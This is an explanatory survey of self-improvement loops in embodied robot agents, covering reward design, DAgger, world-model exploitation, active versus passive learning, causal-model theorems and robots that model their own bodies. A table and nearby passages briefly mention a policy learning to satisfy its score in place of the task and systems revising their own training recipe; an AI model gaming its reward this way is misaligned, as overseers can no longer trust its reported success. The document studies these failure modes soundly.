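# Learning from Self-Generated Experience: Self-Improvement Loops and Robustness in Embodied Agents

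## What a self-improvement loop is

A self-improvement loop is a training procedure in which an embodied agent collects data by acting, learns from it, and then acts again using what it has learned. An embodied agent is a system that senses and acts through a body, such as a physical robot or a character in a simulated world. The more familiar way to train one is to record people doing the task and teach the agent to copy them. Some researchers expect agents that learn from their own attempts to be more robust, meaning that they keep performing when conditions differ from those of training, including conditions caused by their own mistakes.

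A robot arm has to push a block across a table to a target. Its *observation* consists of a camera image of the table and the readings from its joints. The arm's controller uses the observation to compute an *action*, such as a short move to the left. Before the arm moves, a second program, the predictor, predicts that the block will slide straight towards the target. The next image shows that the arm's tip hit the block off-centre, so the block turned and slid to one side. The system stores this evidence that the prediction was wrong. The arm keeps pushing until the block reaches the target or time runs out, and then a person or a program has to judge whether the attempt succeeded. After enough attempts, a training run adjusts the controller to repeat the pushes that worked and the predictor to predict the effect of off-centre contact correctly. The arm then goes back to the table with the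 new software. One pass through this process is called a *round*.

The agent's *policy* is the controller, the rule or network that chooses the next action from the observation. Its *world model* is the predictor, and its *success detector* is whatever decides whether the block arrived. A *real attempt* is a try on the actual table, while an *imagined attempt* is a sequence of actions and outcomes that the world model generates without moving the arm.

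*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) applied a loop of this kind to LanguageTable, where a robot arm pushes blocks around a table according to written instructions. The starting policy, trained to copy human demonstrations, succeeded 45% of the time. Autonomous practice that added 10% to the robot time raised this to 75%, whereas eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. During practice, one person watched several robots and ended an attempt when a station got into a bad state.

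### Rewards, models and demonstrations

A *reward* is a number that scores what the agent has done. In the simplest case, it is 1 if a block is on the target and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that change a policy so that it earns more reward. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that on a real robot, a person, a hand-written check or a learned model has to supply the rewards. A single score at the end of an attempt also gives little indication of which pushes mattered, so many methods also learn a *value function*, which estimates how well things will go from a given situation.

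In the system that Ghasemipour and colleagues built, one learned quantity does nearly all of this work. They trained a network on the demonstrations to estimate, from an observation *o* and a goal *g*, how many time steps remained until the goal. If *d(o, g)* is that estimate, the reward for an action is the amount by which it falls:

r(t) = d(o(t), g) − d(o(t+1), g)

A push that reduces *d*, the estimated number of steps to the goal, from twenty to sixteen earns a reward of 4, and a push that knocks the block behind the target earns a negative reward. Since a small *d* means that the goal is near, minus *d* is a value function. The success detector uses the same estimate and counts an attempt as successful once *d* is very small.

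The estimate can track fairly intricate events. Ghasemipour and colleagues also used a two-armed robot called Aloha, which had to insert a peg into a socket. In one attempt, the policy dropped the peg, and *d* rose. It picked the peg up again at an angle unfit for insertion, and *d* stayed high. Then it dropped the peg again, which made a proper grasp possible, and *d* fell. The training step makes an action more or less likely depending on the rewards that followed it. It discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

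That system is *model-free*. Its policy improves only through real attempts, and no part of it predicts the next image. *Model-based* reinforcement learning adds a world model, which the agent can use to compare the likely results of several pushes before making one, or to train its policy on imagined attempts. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) starts from the classical form, in which a world model takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model more broadly, as one that takes the history so far and a candidate series of actions and gives probabilities for what follows over some stretch of time. It may predict camera images, object positions, contact forces or just future rewards.

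The main reason to train a policy inside a learned world model is that real attempts are slow, wear out hardware, can do irreversible damage, and each require a physical robot. But a learned model has errors, and a policy trained inside it may score well because of those errors without doing well in reality, a problem called *model exploitation*.

*Imitation learning* needs no reward. In its basic form, behaviour cloning, the policy learns to reproduce the action a person took in each recorded situation. Luo and colleagues describe the standard weakness, which is that small errors compound. If the arm's tip slips round the block into a position that appears in no demonstration, the policy may not produce a good action. Imitation is still a sensible place to begin, because an arm that moves at random will seldom get a block to a target and so has hardly any successes to learn from.

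The policy at the start of a loop is now often a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot actions. Developers usually build a VLA on a model already trained on images and text. Well-known examples are RT-2, OpenVLA and π0. Wang and colleagues class a VLA as primarily a policy, and count it as a world model only if a predicted outcome influences its training or its actions.

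### The loop as an update rule

The same survey puts the whole loop into two lines. Let D(k) be the data set at round k, π the policy, M the world model, and C the model that supplies rewards or values, here taken to include the success detector. Then:

D(k+1) = D(k) ∪ collect[π(k), M(k), C(k)]

(π, M, C)(k+1) = update[D(k+1); π(k), M(k), C(k)]

The current agent adds its real or imagined attempts to the data set, and the update refits one or more of the three models on the enlarged set. The initial data set, D(0), often consists of human demonstrations. After that, the agent's own behaviour determines what it can learn. An arm that has learned to keep blocks away from the table's edge produces almost no further data about the edge, which becomes a problem if a block ends up there.

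Working systems often use only part of the rule. Ghasemipour and colleagues refit only the policy. A frozen copy of the original network supplies the rewards and success judgments throughout, and the software empties the data store after each batch of updates. They gave up reusing old data to make training more stable.

Wang and colleagues sort improvement loops by the part that changes: the data, the reward, the policy or the world model. They also list how each can go wrong once its errors feed back into it.

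| Part | What changes, for the arm | How errors can feed on themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Which pushes the arm tries and which recordings enter training | Coverage narrows towards what the world model already predicts well |
| Reward | How the system scores an attempt | The policy learns to satisfy the score instead of the task |
| Policy | Which push the arm makes in a given situation | Behaviour improves inside the world model and gets worse on the table |
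| World model | Where the system expects the block to go | The model forgets rare events and absorbs the current policy's bias |

Several of these usually change at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Suppose the world model's average error falls over ten rounds. The model may have learned about off-centre contact, or the policy may have stopped making off-centre pushes, which the model would still predict as badly as before. Similarly, an apparent gain in the policy may come from a new bias in the model. Wang and colleagues also distinguish a single useful update from sustained improvement. One comparison against a matched alternative can establish the first, but the second requires measurements over repeated updates.

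### Three kinds of robustness

All robustness concerns *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets. For an embodied agent, this difference can have three separate origins, and handling one well is only weak evidence that the agent can handle the others.

The agent may have caused the problem itself. For example, the arm clips the block and knocks it into a corner, and the policy has to get the arm's tip behind the block again. The table and the arm haven't changed. The agent needs to be capable of *recovery from its own errors*, as it did when it dropped the peg.

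*Tolerance of changed surroundings* is the ability to cope with changes outside the agent, such as a heavier block, a stickier table or different light. Wang and colleagues judge that knowledge of the geometry of free space, and of the fact that objects persist when out of sight, transfers widely, while knowledge of contact transfers only after adjustment for differences in material, tool and motor.

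*Adaptation to a changed body* matters when the tip wears down, a technician replaces a motor, or the same policy has to run on another make of arm. The agent's commands then have different effects, so a move that used to nudge the block now misses it. The agent may need a new way to reach the same goal.

Wang and colleagues propose tests that separate adapting to a new body from adapting to a new environment. Experimenters would change the body while keeping the task fixed, change the objects, scene or dynamics while keeping the body fixed, and then change both and measure how much adaptation the agent needs. They want reports to state how many real transitions the adaptation used. None of these tests isolates recovery. To test that, an experimenter would have to put the agent into the kinds of trouble it gets itself into. The success rate on a practised task mixes recovery with plain competence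 and doesn't measure how well the agent would handle a new table or a new arm.

The distinction matters even when nobody plans to test for changes, because practice can alter a robot's surroundings and, if it continues long enough, will alter its body. Luo and colleagues note that objects move, grippers wear and calibration drifts while a robot practises, and that restoring an earlier version of the software does not repair a damaged object.

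### Where the loop begins and ends

In a self-improvement loop, each retrained policy gathers the data for the next version. A company that collects a thousand new demonstrations, retrains its robot's policy on them once and ships the result has only fine-tuned the policy. Retraining once on a batch of the robot's own attempts would complete only one round. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term self-improvement for changes that the agent keeps and reuses over repeated cycles. Its stricter standard accepts a change only if the success rate does not fall on later tasks that played no part in producing the change. Many of the systems it reviews apply a weaker check.

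Adjustments that vanish at the end of an attempt do not count either. Luo and colleagues illustrate this boundary with Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method that infers the robot's current conditions from its recent history and retains nothing afterwards. Surveys disagree more about what people may do inside the loop. Luo and colleagues allow human demonstrations, corrections, resets and approvals. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, require that no human write into the robot's models, the software around them or the procedure that updates them.

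*Recursive self-improvement* is a stronger notion, and the two are easy to run together. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, separate them with a pair of equations. Write x for everything the agent has learned and φ for the procedure that selects experience, scores it and turns it into updates:

x(k+1) = U[φ(k); x(k), D(k)]

φ(k+1) = R[φ(k), x(k), D(k)]

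In an ordinary loop, the arm gets better at pushing blocks, but φ, the engineers' recipe for practice, never changes. The loop becomes recursive when the system itself revises the recipe and trains with the revised version. For instance, it might find that it has too few recordings of off-centre contact and rewrite its rule for choosing which pushes to practise.

A rewritten rule may be no better than the old one. Han and colleagues would test this by giving both versions the same starting policy and resources, then comparing the resulting policies. Robotics already has some of the tools for this. Luo and colleagues cite ENPIRE, in which coding agents modify the training software based on robot experiments. But Zhou and colleagues conclude that no system in the literature they surveyed meets their definition of the recursive form, and Luo and colleagues find that physical studies have not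 yet isolated any gain from recursion. The robot results so far are therefore best read as results about ordinary loops, in which people designed the recipe.

### Early versions

The idea is more than thirty years old. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Richard Sutton summarised his work on Dyna, a 1990 design that alternates between learning by trial and error in the world and learning from a world model it builds. He tested it in a changed environment by blocking the short route through a maze; two of three versions found the longer route, and the third stayed stuck. Sutton (1991) acknowledged in the abstract of *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning and Reacting* that such learned models are "ofttimes incorrect". In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (1991) gave the agent a reason to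 seek out those errors. He rewarded a controller when its actions led to better predictions, whereas his version from the year before had rewarded the prediction errors themselves. Yann LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper from his time at Meta, put a world model at the centre of a proposed architecture for autonomous agents. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes its six modules, including an actor that proposes actions, a cost module that scores predicted states, and a configurator that sets up the other modules for each task. In 2025, Sutton and David Silver argued that agents should learn mainly from their own experience.

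## Why an agent's own experience might make it robust

The argument that practice makes an agent robust has three premises. The first is that a policy trained on demonstrations makes small errors that lead it into situations missing from the demonstrations but covered by its own attempts. The second is that an agent learns more by acting than by watching the same events. The third is that coping with changed conditions requires knowledge of cause and effect, which an agent can gain by intervening in the world. Theorems and experiments partly support each premise, but they do not show that a robot left to practise alone will become robust.

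### Errors that compound

Suppose a policy that copies demonstrations picks the wrong action on 1% of steps in situations the demonstrator reached. If each mistake affected only that step, the policy would average one wrong step in a 100-step task. But if the first mistake puts the arm's tip somewhere no demonstration went, and the policy gets every later step wrong, the average rises to about 37. On a ten-step task, the same policy would average about half a wrong step, so making the task ten times longer produces about seventy times as many wrong steps.

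Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general result. Let *e* be the error rate in the expert's situations and *T* the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then:

cost of imitator ≤ cost of expert + T²e

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, T²e is 100, which is the maximum cost of an attempt, so the bound rules nothing out. But in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T, so the bound is not merely pessimistic.

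Their remedy, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), begins with ordinary imitation. The learner then runs its own policy, and for each state it reaches, the expert supplies the action he would have taken there. These labelled states join all the earlier data, a new policy trains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, the best of the resulting policies satisfies:

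cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + uTe + a constant

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always correct a mistake with one extra step, u is 1 and uTe is also 1, compared with 100 for plain imitation. But if a mistake can knock the block off the table and ruin the attempt, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation. The comparison also makes DAgger look somewhat better than it is, because e in its bound is the error rate over the states that the learners themselves reached, which may be harder to get right than the states the expert visits.

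The difference was large in practice. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart. When it learned only from a person's laps, it kept falling off the track, and further laps did not help because they were much alike and contained hardly any recoveries. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of getting free. A similar gap in the demonstrations may explain why Ghasemipour and colleagues' block-pushing policy improved less from eight times as many demonstrations than from a little practice.

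DAgger gets its answers from an expert, though, and a robot practising alone has none. It can reach the awkward position by itself, but nobody tells it what to do there. At best, it learns afterwards whether the thing it tried worked, and it has to find the recovery by trial and error. (The Mario expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, a luxury that no physical robot enjoys.)

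Recent systems mostly use some kind of teacher. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a human operator corrected a two-armed robot as it folded boxes and hung jackets, producing 60 corrected attempts per task in each of two rounds. In *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), a coding agent compares a VLA's failed and successful attempts in simulation, then writes small programs that act as experts for the weaknesses it finds. Even *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) takes its recovery labels only from a teacher's accepted actions. The learner's failures are used to diagnose what went wrong.

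Imitation may be less fragile than the T² bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the penalty comes from the way the policy is trained. When training maximises the probability the policy gives to the expert's actions, the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert is deterministic, the same policy is used at every step, and the policy class contains the expert. Under those conditions, asking the expert for labels during learning cannot improve the guarantee without further assumptions about the policies. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to allow for task length, the shortfall did not grow as the task got longer.

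The problem is worse for most robots, because their actions are continuous. A policy has to choose a force or an angle, and it will never match the expert's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would copy the expert poorly. Any smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert well makes at least one of the two unstable. The result applies to every method that learns such a policy from the demonstrations alone.

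An imitator's errors can compound badly, but practice is only one of several remedies, and the others are already common in robotics. Simchowitz and colleagues show that sufficiently varied demonstrations limit this compounding. Their simulations also favour diffusion policies, which generate actions from random noise, and *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise pairs chunking with more exploratory demonstrations. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains, longer chunks leave fewer decisions at which errors can compound. The drawback is that the arm doesn't react to new images until it finishes the chunk.

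### The same argument for world models

The lack of an expert matters much less when the agent is correcting a world model, because the next image shows what the model should have predicted. Ross and Bagnell (2012) analyzed the benefits of this in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

They begin with the simple approach of collecting data once, fitting a model to it and computing the policy that looks best according to the model. The result may be much worse than the model's average error suggests. For any rival policy one might compare it with:

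cost of new policy ≤ cost of rival + planning error + ½(c_new + c_rival) × H × model error

H is a scaling constant. The factor *c* measures how badly the data covers a policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often that combination occurs in the data. If pushes at the table's edge make up 0.1% of the data and 20% of what the new policy does, c_new is at least 200. A model that is accurate on average may then be badly wrong about the situations the policy encounters most. Planning steers the policy towards such errors because it favours places where the model underestimates the cost. This is called model exploitation.

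Ross and Bagnell's alternative collects fresh data every round, half from running the current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's behaviour. The model trains on everything gathered so far. The term c_new drops out of the bound because the data now includes the states that the current policy visits. Either the procedure finds a good policy, or no available model fits the pooled data well and the engineers need a better class of models. This assumes that the planner finds a good policy for each model and that the exploration data covers what a good policy would do.

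They tested both approaches on a simulated helicopter that had to hover and to fly circles with its nose pointing inwards. The iterative version did better with every source of exploration data they tried, and it eventually outperformed the expert controller at hovering. An earlier algorithm, which used the expert only in the first round and its own flights after that, improved for a while and then stalled. Ross and Bagnell attributed this to the lack of further exploration data. I think this is the paper's most useful result for judging self-improvement loops, because it suggests that the helicopter needed its own flights to correct the model but that those flights weren't enough on their own.

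 The guarantee also takes the cost function as known, so a robot that has to judge its own success gets less from it.

### Acting and watching

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled pairs of young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement. Only the animal that moved itself developed normal vision. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) reports an equivalent experiment with software that plays Atari games. Two networks with the same architecture started from different random weights and trained on the same data in the same order. The active network chose every move that produced the data, while the passive network played only during tests.

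Across 57 games, the passive player generally did far worse. Both players estimate the value of each possible action and pick the highest. A competent player seldom makes bad moves, so its data contains little about them and the network has to guess their value. When the active player guesses too high, it tries the move, gets a poor result and lowers the estimate. The passive player may make the same kind of mistake, but the data never corrects it. After 100 million steps, the two players preferred different actions in more than three quarters of situations on average.

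In a second version of the experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues removed the difference in starting weights. They trained one player, copied it, froze the original and kept training the copy on the original's games. Although the copy started with a good policy and received data from that same policy, its play deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. In the basic set-up, extra training on the same data also made the passive player worse. When 10–20% of the training data came from the passive player's own games, the gap between the two players shrank substantially, and at 50% it vanished.

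This is good evidence that a learner needs data about the mistakes it is itself inclined to make, but weaker evidence against learning by watching in general. The passive player did better when the active one made more random moves, which put more bad moves into the data. It also did much better when it learned to reproduce the active network's value estimates directly, and in some games it then matched the active player. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that passive learners can acquire strategies for experimenting and use them once they are able to act, particularly if the training data includes explanations. The paper still predicts that active training will generally produce more robust strategies. The Atari experiment doesn't test this prediction, because it measured both players on the game they had trained on.

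### What robustness implies about causal knowledge

Suppose all the heavy blocks in a robot arm's training data happen to be red. A model that predicts weight from colour will do well until someone paints a light block red. A *causal model* represents what depends on what, so it can predict the effect of an outside change, or *intervention*, such as repainting a block.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Here, the agent is told what has changed and must make a good decision without retraining. The changes include fixing a variable, shifting its value, and choosing at random among several such changes. If the agent decides optimally under all of them, one can recover the causal structure and probabilities of everything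 that affects its success from its decisions alone, apart from some finely tuned exceptions. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, one can still recover an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its prediction. Suppose a robot earns a point for correctly predicting whether a block will slide. An experimenter announces that he will oil the table with probability *q* and otherwise clamp the block so that it can't move. As he raises *q*, the robot switches from predicting "no" to predicting "yes" at *q* = 0.625. An optimal predictor switches when the overall probability of sliding reaches 0.5, so the chance that the block slides on an oiled table must be 0.5 / 0.625, or 0.8. Enough questions of this kind recover the whole causal model.

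In this example, the prediction has no effect on the block. Richens and Everitt assume throughout that an agent's decisions do not affect its environment, which excludes nearly everything a robot does. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment.

A related theorem concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that can carry out sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, with a success rate at most a fraction *δ* below the best possible. From such an agent's choices, one can estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate satisfies:

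error ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose an agent handles sequences of 51 sub-goals with δ = 0.1. If an off-centre push has an even chance of turning the block, that probability can be estimated from the agent's policy to within about 0.11. For an event with a true probability of 1%, the permitted error is about 2 percentage points, so the agent could meet the standard while knowing nothing about the event. This gap matters if the event is a rare accident from which a robust robot should recover. An agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

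The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed world with fixed rules, where the agent can reach any state from any other. Real robots see only part of their surroundings, and wear and breakage violate the other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the full-observation requirement. But competence at many goals still doesn't imply robustness. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one.

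Both theorems show that an agent with a certain ability must have certain knowledge, but they don't specify how it acquired either. Richens and colleagues trained their test agent in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions, using data from a random policy, so the agent chose none of the actions in its data. The theorems also don't favour an explicit world model over a model-free policy, since the knowledge may be implicit in the policy. However, Richens and colleagues see the theorems as a reason to build an explicit model, and they argue that some learning during deployment will be necessary wherever an adequate model can't be learned in advance.

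Richens and Everitt's discussion of training data offers a better argument for acting. Without further assumptions, observation alone generally cannot show which of two correlated things causes the other. Interventions can, and every push of the robot's arm is an intervention. But an agent may need an impractical number of them. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) found that interventions helped causal world models generalise, but concluded that learning robust causal representations from raw, correlated sensor readings with few interventions is "practically intractable". The interventions also don't have to be the agent's own. A data set of varied pushes by other robots might work too, if it includes the situations in which this robot's beliefs are wrong.

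### Experience in the world or in a simulator

Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) turns considerations like these into a general programme. They argue that imitating human data is approaching its limits and that agents should learn from long streams of their own interaction. Rewards would come from measurable effects in the environment instead of a person's opinion of a proposed action, as they often do today. An agent could also learn a world model and correct it as it observes the consequences of its actions.

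Sutton's work with Khurram Javed offers a reason why an agent should never stop learning. Their *big-world hypothesis*, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents it, holds that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, and that growing computing power won't change this. Such an agent cannot store everything it might need, however long it trains beforehand. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues conclude in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) that it must keep taking in information and choose what to keep and what to discard. This is quite plausible for a household robot, because the training data can't include every kitchen, but the robot only has to know the one it works in.

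*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the more optimistic view that large models trained on varied data converge on a common representation of reality. If they do, a learned simulator could become accurate enough for agents trained in it to work in the real world without further learning.

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, a 2026 essay, Vedder favors conventional simulators, in which engineers write the physics by hand. He expects robotics to follow language models, which learned first by large-scale imitation and then by reinforcement learning. He cites GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model whose training included first-person video and recordings of people operating robots. It can control robots on basic tasks without special training. Vedder doesn't think imitation will be enough, because current robot models are unreliable and he considers it untenable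 for people to correct them, as in DAgger, for every new task. He proposes recreating real situations in a simulator, running reinforcement learning there, and transferring the policy back to the robot.

Vedder therefore accepts much of the case for experience and mainly disputes where the agent should get it. Attempts in a simulator are also self-generated experience: they expose the policy to the consequences of its own errors and let it intervene as often as the available compute allows. The experimental evidence in this section fits his position at least as well as Silver and Sutton's, since the karts, the Atari players and the helicopter all existed only in software.

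The analogy with language models is weaker. A mathematics problem is the same in training as in use, whereas a simulated table only approximates a real one. Practice in the simulator can prepare a policy for differences that engineers thought to include, such as a range of weights and frictions. If the real gripper has worn in a way that nobody modelled, more simulated practice won't reveal it, but a real attempt might. Neither the theorems nor the game experiments can show how often robots meet such changes, or whether they learn from them quickly enough to matter.

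## Testing predictions and repairing the world model

When a robot's gripper wears down, the first sign is an action whose result differs from the world model's prediction. To use that sign, the agent has to predict the outcome of an action, act, measure the error, assign the error to a cause, and update the part of the model that represents the cause. Measuring the error and updating the model are mostly routine, but finding the cause is much harder. A repair based on the wrong cause can make the model worse.

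### A block that stops short

Suppose the arm's world model consists of a single rule, distance = k × push, with distance in centimetres and k starting at 1. The arm pushes a block with strength 10. The model predicts 10 cm, but the camera shows that the block slid only 7 cm. The prediction would have been right if k had been 0.7. The model could adopt 0.7 at once, but a single push may be unrepresentative, so the usual update goes only part of the way:

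new k = old k + step size × (observed distance / push − old k)

With a step size of 0.5, k becomes 0.85. The arm repeats the push, the model predicts 8.5 cm, the block again slides 7 cm, and k falls to 0.775. Each repetition halves the remaining error. A smaller step size makes the model less sensitive to a single unusual result but slower to learn. At 0.1, the model needs about seven pushes to halve its error.

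This update assigns every error to k, which stands for the friction of the whole table. But both pushes may have taken place on a sticky patch of spilled juice, with k still 1 everywhere else. If the arm now has to move a block 10 cm across the clean part, it uses a k of 0.775 and calculates that it needs a push of 12.9, which sends the block almost 3 cm too far. With the original k of 1, it would have used a push of 10 and moved the block the right distance.

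More data won't fix the problem. If the arm pushes with strength 10 alternately on the patch and on the clean table, k ends up switching between 0.8 and 0.9. The model then predicts 8 cm on the clean table, where the block slides 10 cm, and 9 cm on the patch, where it slides 7 cm, so it is wrong by 2 cm every time. Keeping k at 1 instead of repeatedly repairing it would reduce the average error to 1.5 cm, because the model would be right on the clean table and wrong by 3 cm on the patch.

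A better model would let k depend on the block's position, so that an error on the patch changed the predictions only near the patch. But a richer model allows more explanations of the same evidence. Two short slides at one spot could result from a sticky patch, a sticky table, a heavier block or a weak motor. The two slides alone can't distinguish these causes, but a push somewhere else would help.

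### Robots that model their own bodies

The cause is easier to find if the designers allow only a few possible causes. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson did this with a four-legged robot that had to work out the shape of its own body. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its main body tilted, but no information about how its parts fitted together. After a first random movement, a program constructed 15 simulated bodies that could account for the measured tilt. The robot then made the movement for which the simulated bodies' predicted tilts differed most, and the program revised them to fit the new measurement too. After 16 movements, the program used the best simulated body to search for a way to walk forward.

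The program found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs. For the walking experiments, the team used the model from the run in which the candidates agreed most closely. Gaits designed with that model generally moved the real robot forward, though the distances differed somewhat from the predictions. The team attributed the differences mostly to friction and to symmetrical postures from which the robot could move either way.

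Then the robot lost the lower part of one leg. The program started again from its earlier model, and after another 16 movements its estimate of the damaged leg's length differed from the true length of 9.7 cm by an average of 2.2 cm. A new search on the revised model produced a different gait, and the robot moved forward again.

Each run used roughly 250,000 or more simulations but only 16 physical movements. Needing few physical movements matters for a machine such as a planetary rover, which can't try hundreds of thousands of them after being damaged. "It may damage itself further or fall off a cliff," Bongard explained in Scientific American.

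The experiment showed that a robot can diagnose damage from its own movements and use the diagnosis to recover. But the diagnosis was unusually easy, because after the damage the program could change only the limb sizes in its model, and the damage happened to be a change in limb size. If the floor had begun to slope instead, the program would have wrongly explained the tilt as a longer or shorter limb.

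Lipson's later work replaced the simulated limbs with neural networks and the tilt sensors with a camera. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) filmed a robot arm making random movements and trained a network on the images. Given the arm's joint angles and a point in space, the network predicts whether the arm occupies that point and whether the camera can see it. Software combines these predictions into an expected silhouette, and training reduces the difference between it and the real one. The network learned the arm's shape from 10,000 images, with no engineering drawings. A planner then used the network to trace a spiral with the arm's tip and to steer the arm around obstacles. The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2025, according to Columbia Engineering.

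To imitate damage, the team fitted the arm with a bent link. The predicted silhouettes no longer matched the real ones, and retraining on new images reduced the mismatch. The team compared retraining on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images. They reported the results for the bent arm as errors in predicted images, which are weaker evidence of recovery than the four-legged robot's new gait. The method also assumes that the camera stays still. If the camera had moved instead, the silhouettes would also have stopped matching, and retraining would probably have adjusted the model of the arm to compensate.

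Other self-models don't separate the causes of a change. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022), also from Lipson's group, describes a network that predicts a robot's future states from its motor commands and the view from its onboard camera. The network learns about mass, shape, friction and delays together, without representing any of them explicitly. Engineers can retrain it after any kind of change, but they can't tell from it whether a leg or the floor has changed. The approach suits bodies that are hard to describe by hand, such as the soft robotic hand in MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves*, which contains no sensors and is controlled using a single camera that records its movement.

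### Corrections within an attempt

A robot slipping down a slope may not have time to find out why. In 2019, Anusha Nagabandi and colleagues trained a dynamics model, a world model of how the robot moves, to adapt from a few moments of recent movement. During training, they updated the network on a short stretch of experience, tested it on the stretch that followed, and then adjusted its starting weights so that such updates would work better. With this method, a small six-legged robot coped with a missing leg, unfamiliar slopes and a load to pull.

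It also compensated for errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. The robot's mechanics hadn't changed, but the dynamics model changed to fit the faulty measurements. This error did little harm because it didn't last, since each update started from the same weights and used only recent data. On the sticky patch, a model updated this way would soon predict that the whole table was sticky, and it would stop soon after contact with the patch ended.

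An, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, leave the weights alone altogether. Their system keeps a running record of how far the predictions have strayed from what the robot observed, and it adds a share of that discrepancy to the next prediction. Let z(t) be the observed state, a compressed description of the camera images and joint readings. Let y(t) be the state that the system has been tracking by prediction, m(t) the change that the original model predicts, and g the step size. Then:

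e(t) = z(t) − y(t)

corrected prediction of z(t+1) = z(t) + m(t) + g × e(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + m(t) + g × e(t)

For the block, with g = 0.5 and repeated pushes of 10, the corrected predictions are 10, 8.5 and 7.75 cm, the same as those from adjusting k. The two methods give different predictions when the push changes. If the table is sticky everywhere, a push of 20 moves the block 14 cm. The adjusted k of 0.775 gives a prediction of 15.5 cm. The feedback method gives 17.75 cm because it stores only the size of the error, not how friction acts, and so subtracts the same 2.25 cm as before.

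An and colleagues prove that the error of the corrected prediction shrinks to zero if the original model's error settles to a constant. Repeated identical pushes on a uniform table meet this condition, but varied pushes don't, nor do pushes that keep moving a block across the edge of a sticky patch.

They use the corrected predictions to steer a diffusion policy as it turns random noise into actions. The world model predicts where the actions would lead, and the system nudges them towards states that resemble those in the demonstrations. On a real arm that started from unfamiliar poses, success at putting a peach in a box rose from 40% to 80%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 20% to 70%, with 20 attempts for each figure. Part of this gain may come from steering with any world model, corrected or not. Three simulated tasks separate the two effects:

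| Simulated task | No steering | Steering, original model | Steering, corrected model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square | 36% | 40% | 40% |
| Transport | 34% | 46% | 54% |
| Tool-Hang | 27% | 22% | 32% |

The correction helped in two of the three tasks. Giving more weight to features the robot can influence raised all three results by a further 4 to 6 points.

Prediction accuracy was also a poor guide to task success. When the experimenters changed the lighting in another set of simulated tasks, the full system cut prediction error by 48% but raised success by only 4.5 percentage points. When they moved objects, it cut prediction error by 12% and raised success by 8 percentage points. Predicting a table's brightness much more accurately does not necessarily make a model much more useful for controlling an arm that has to reach across the table.

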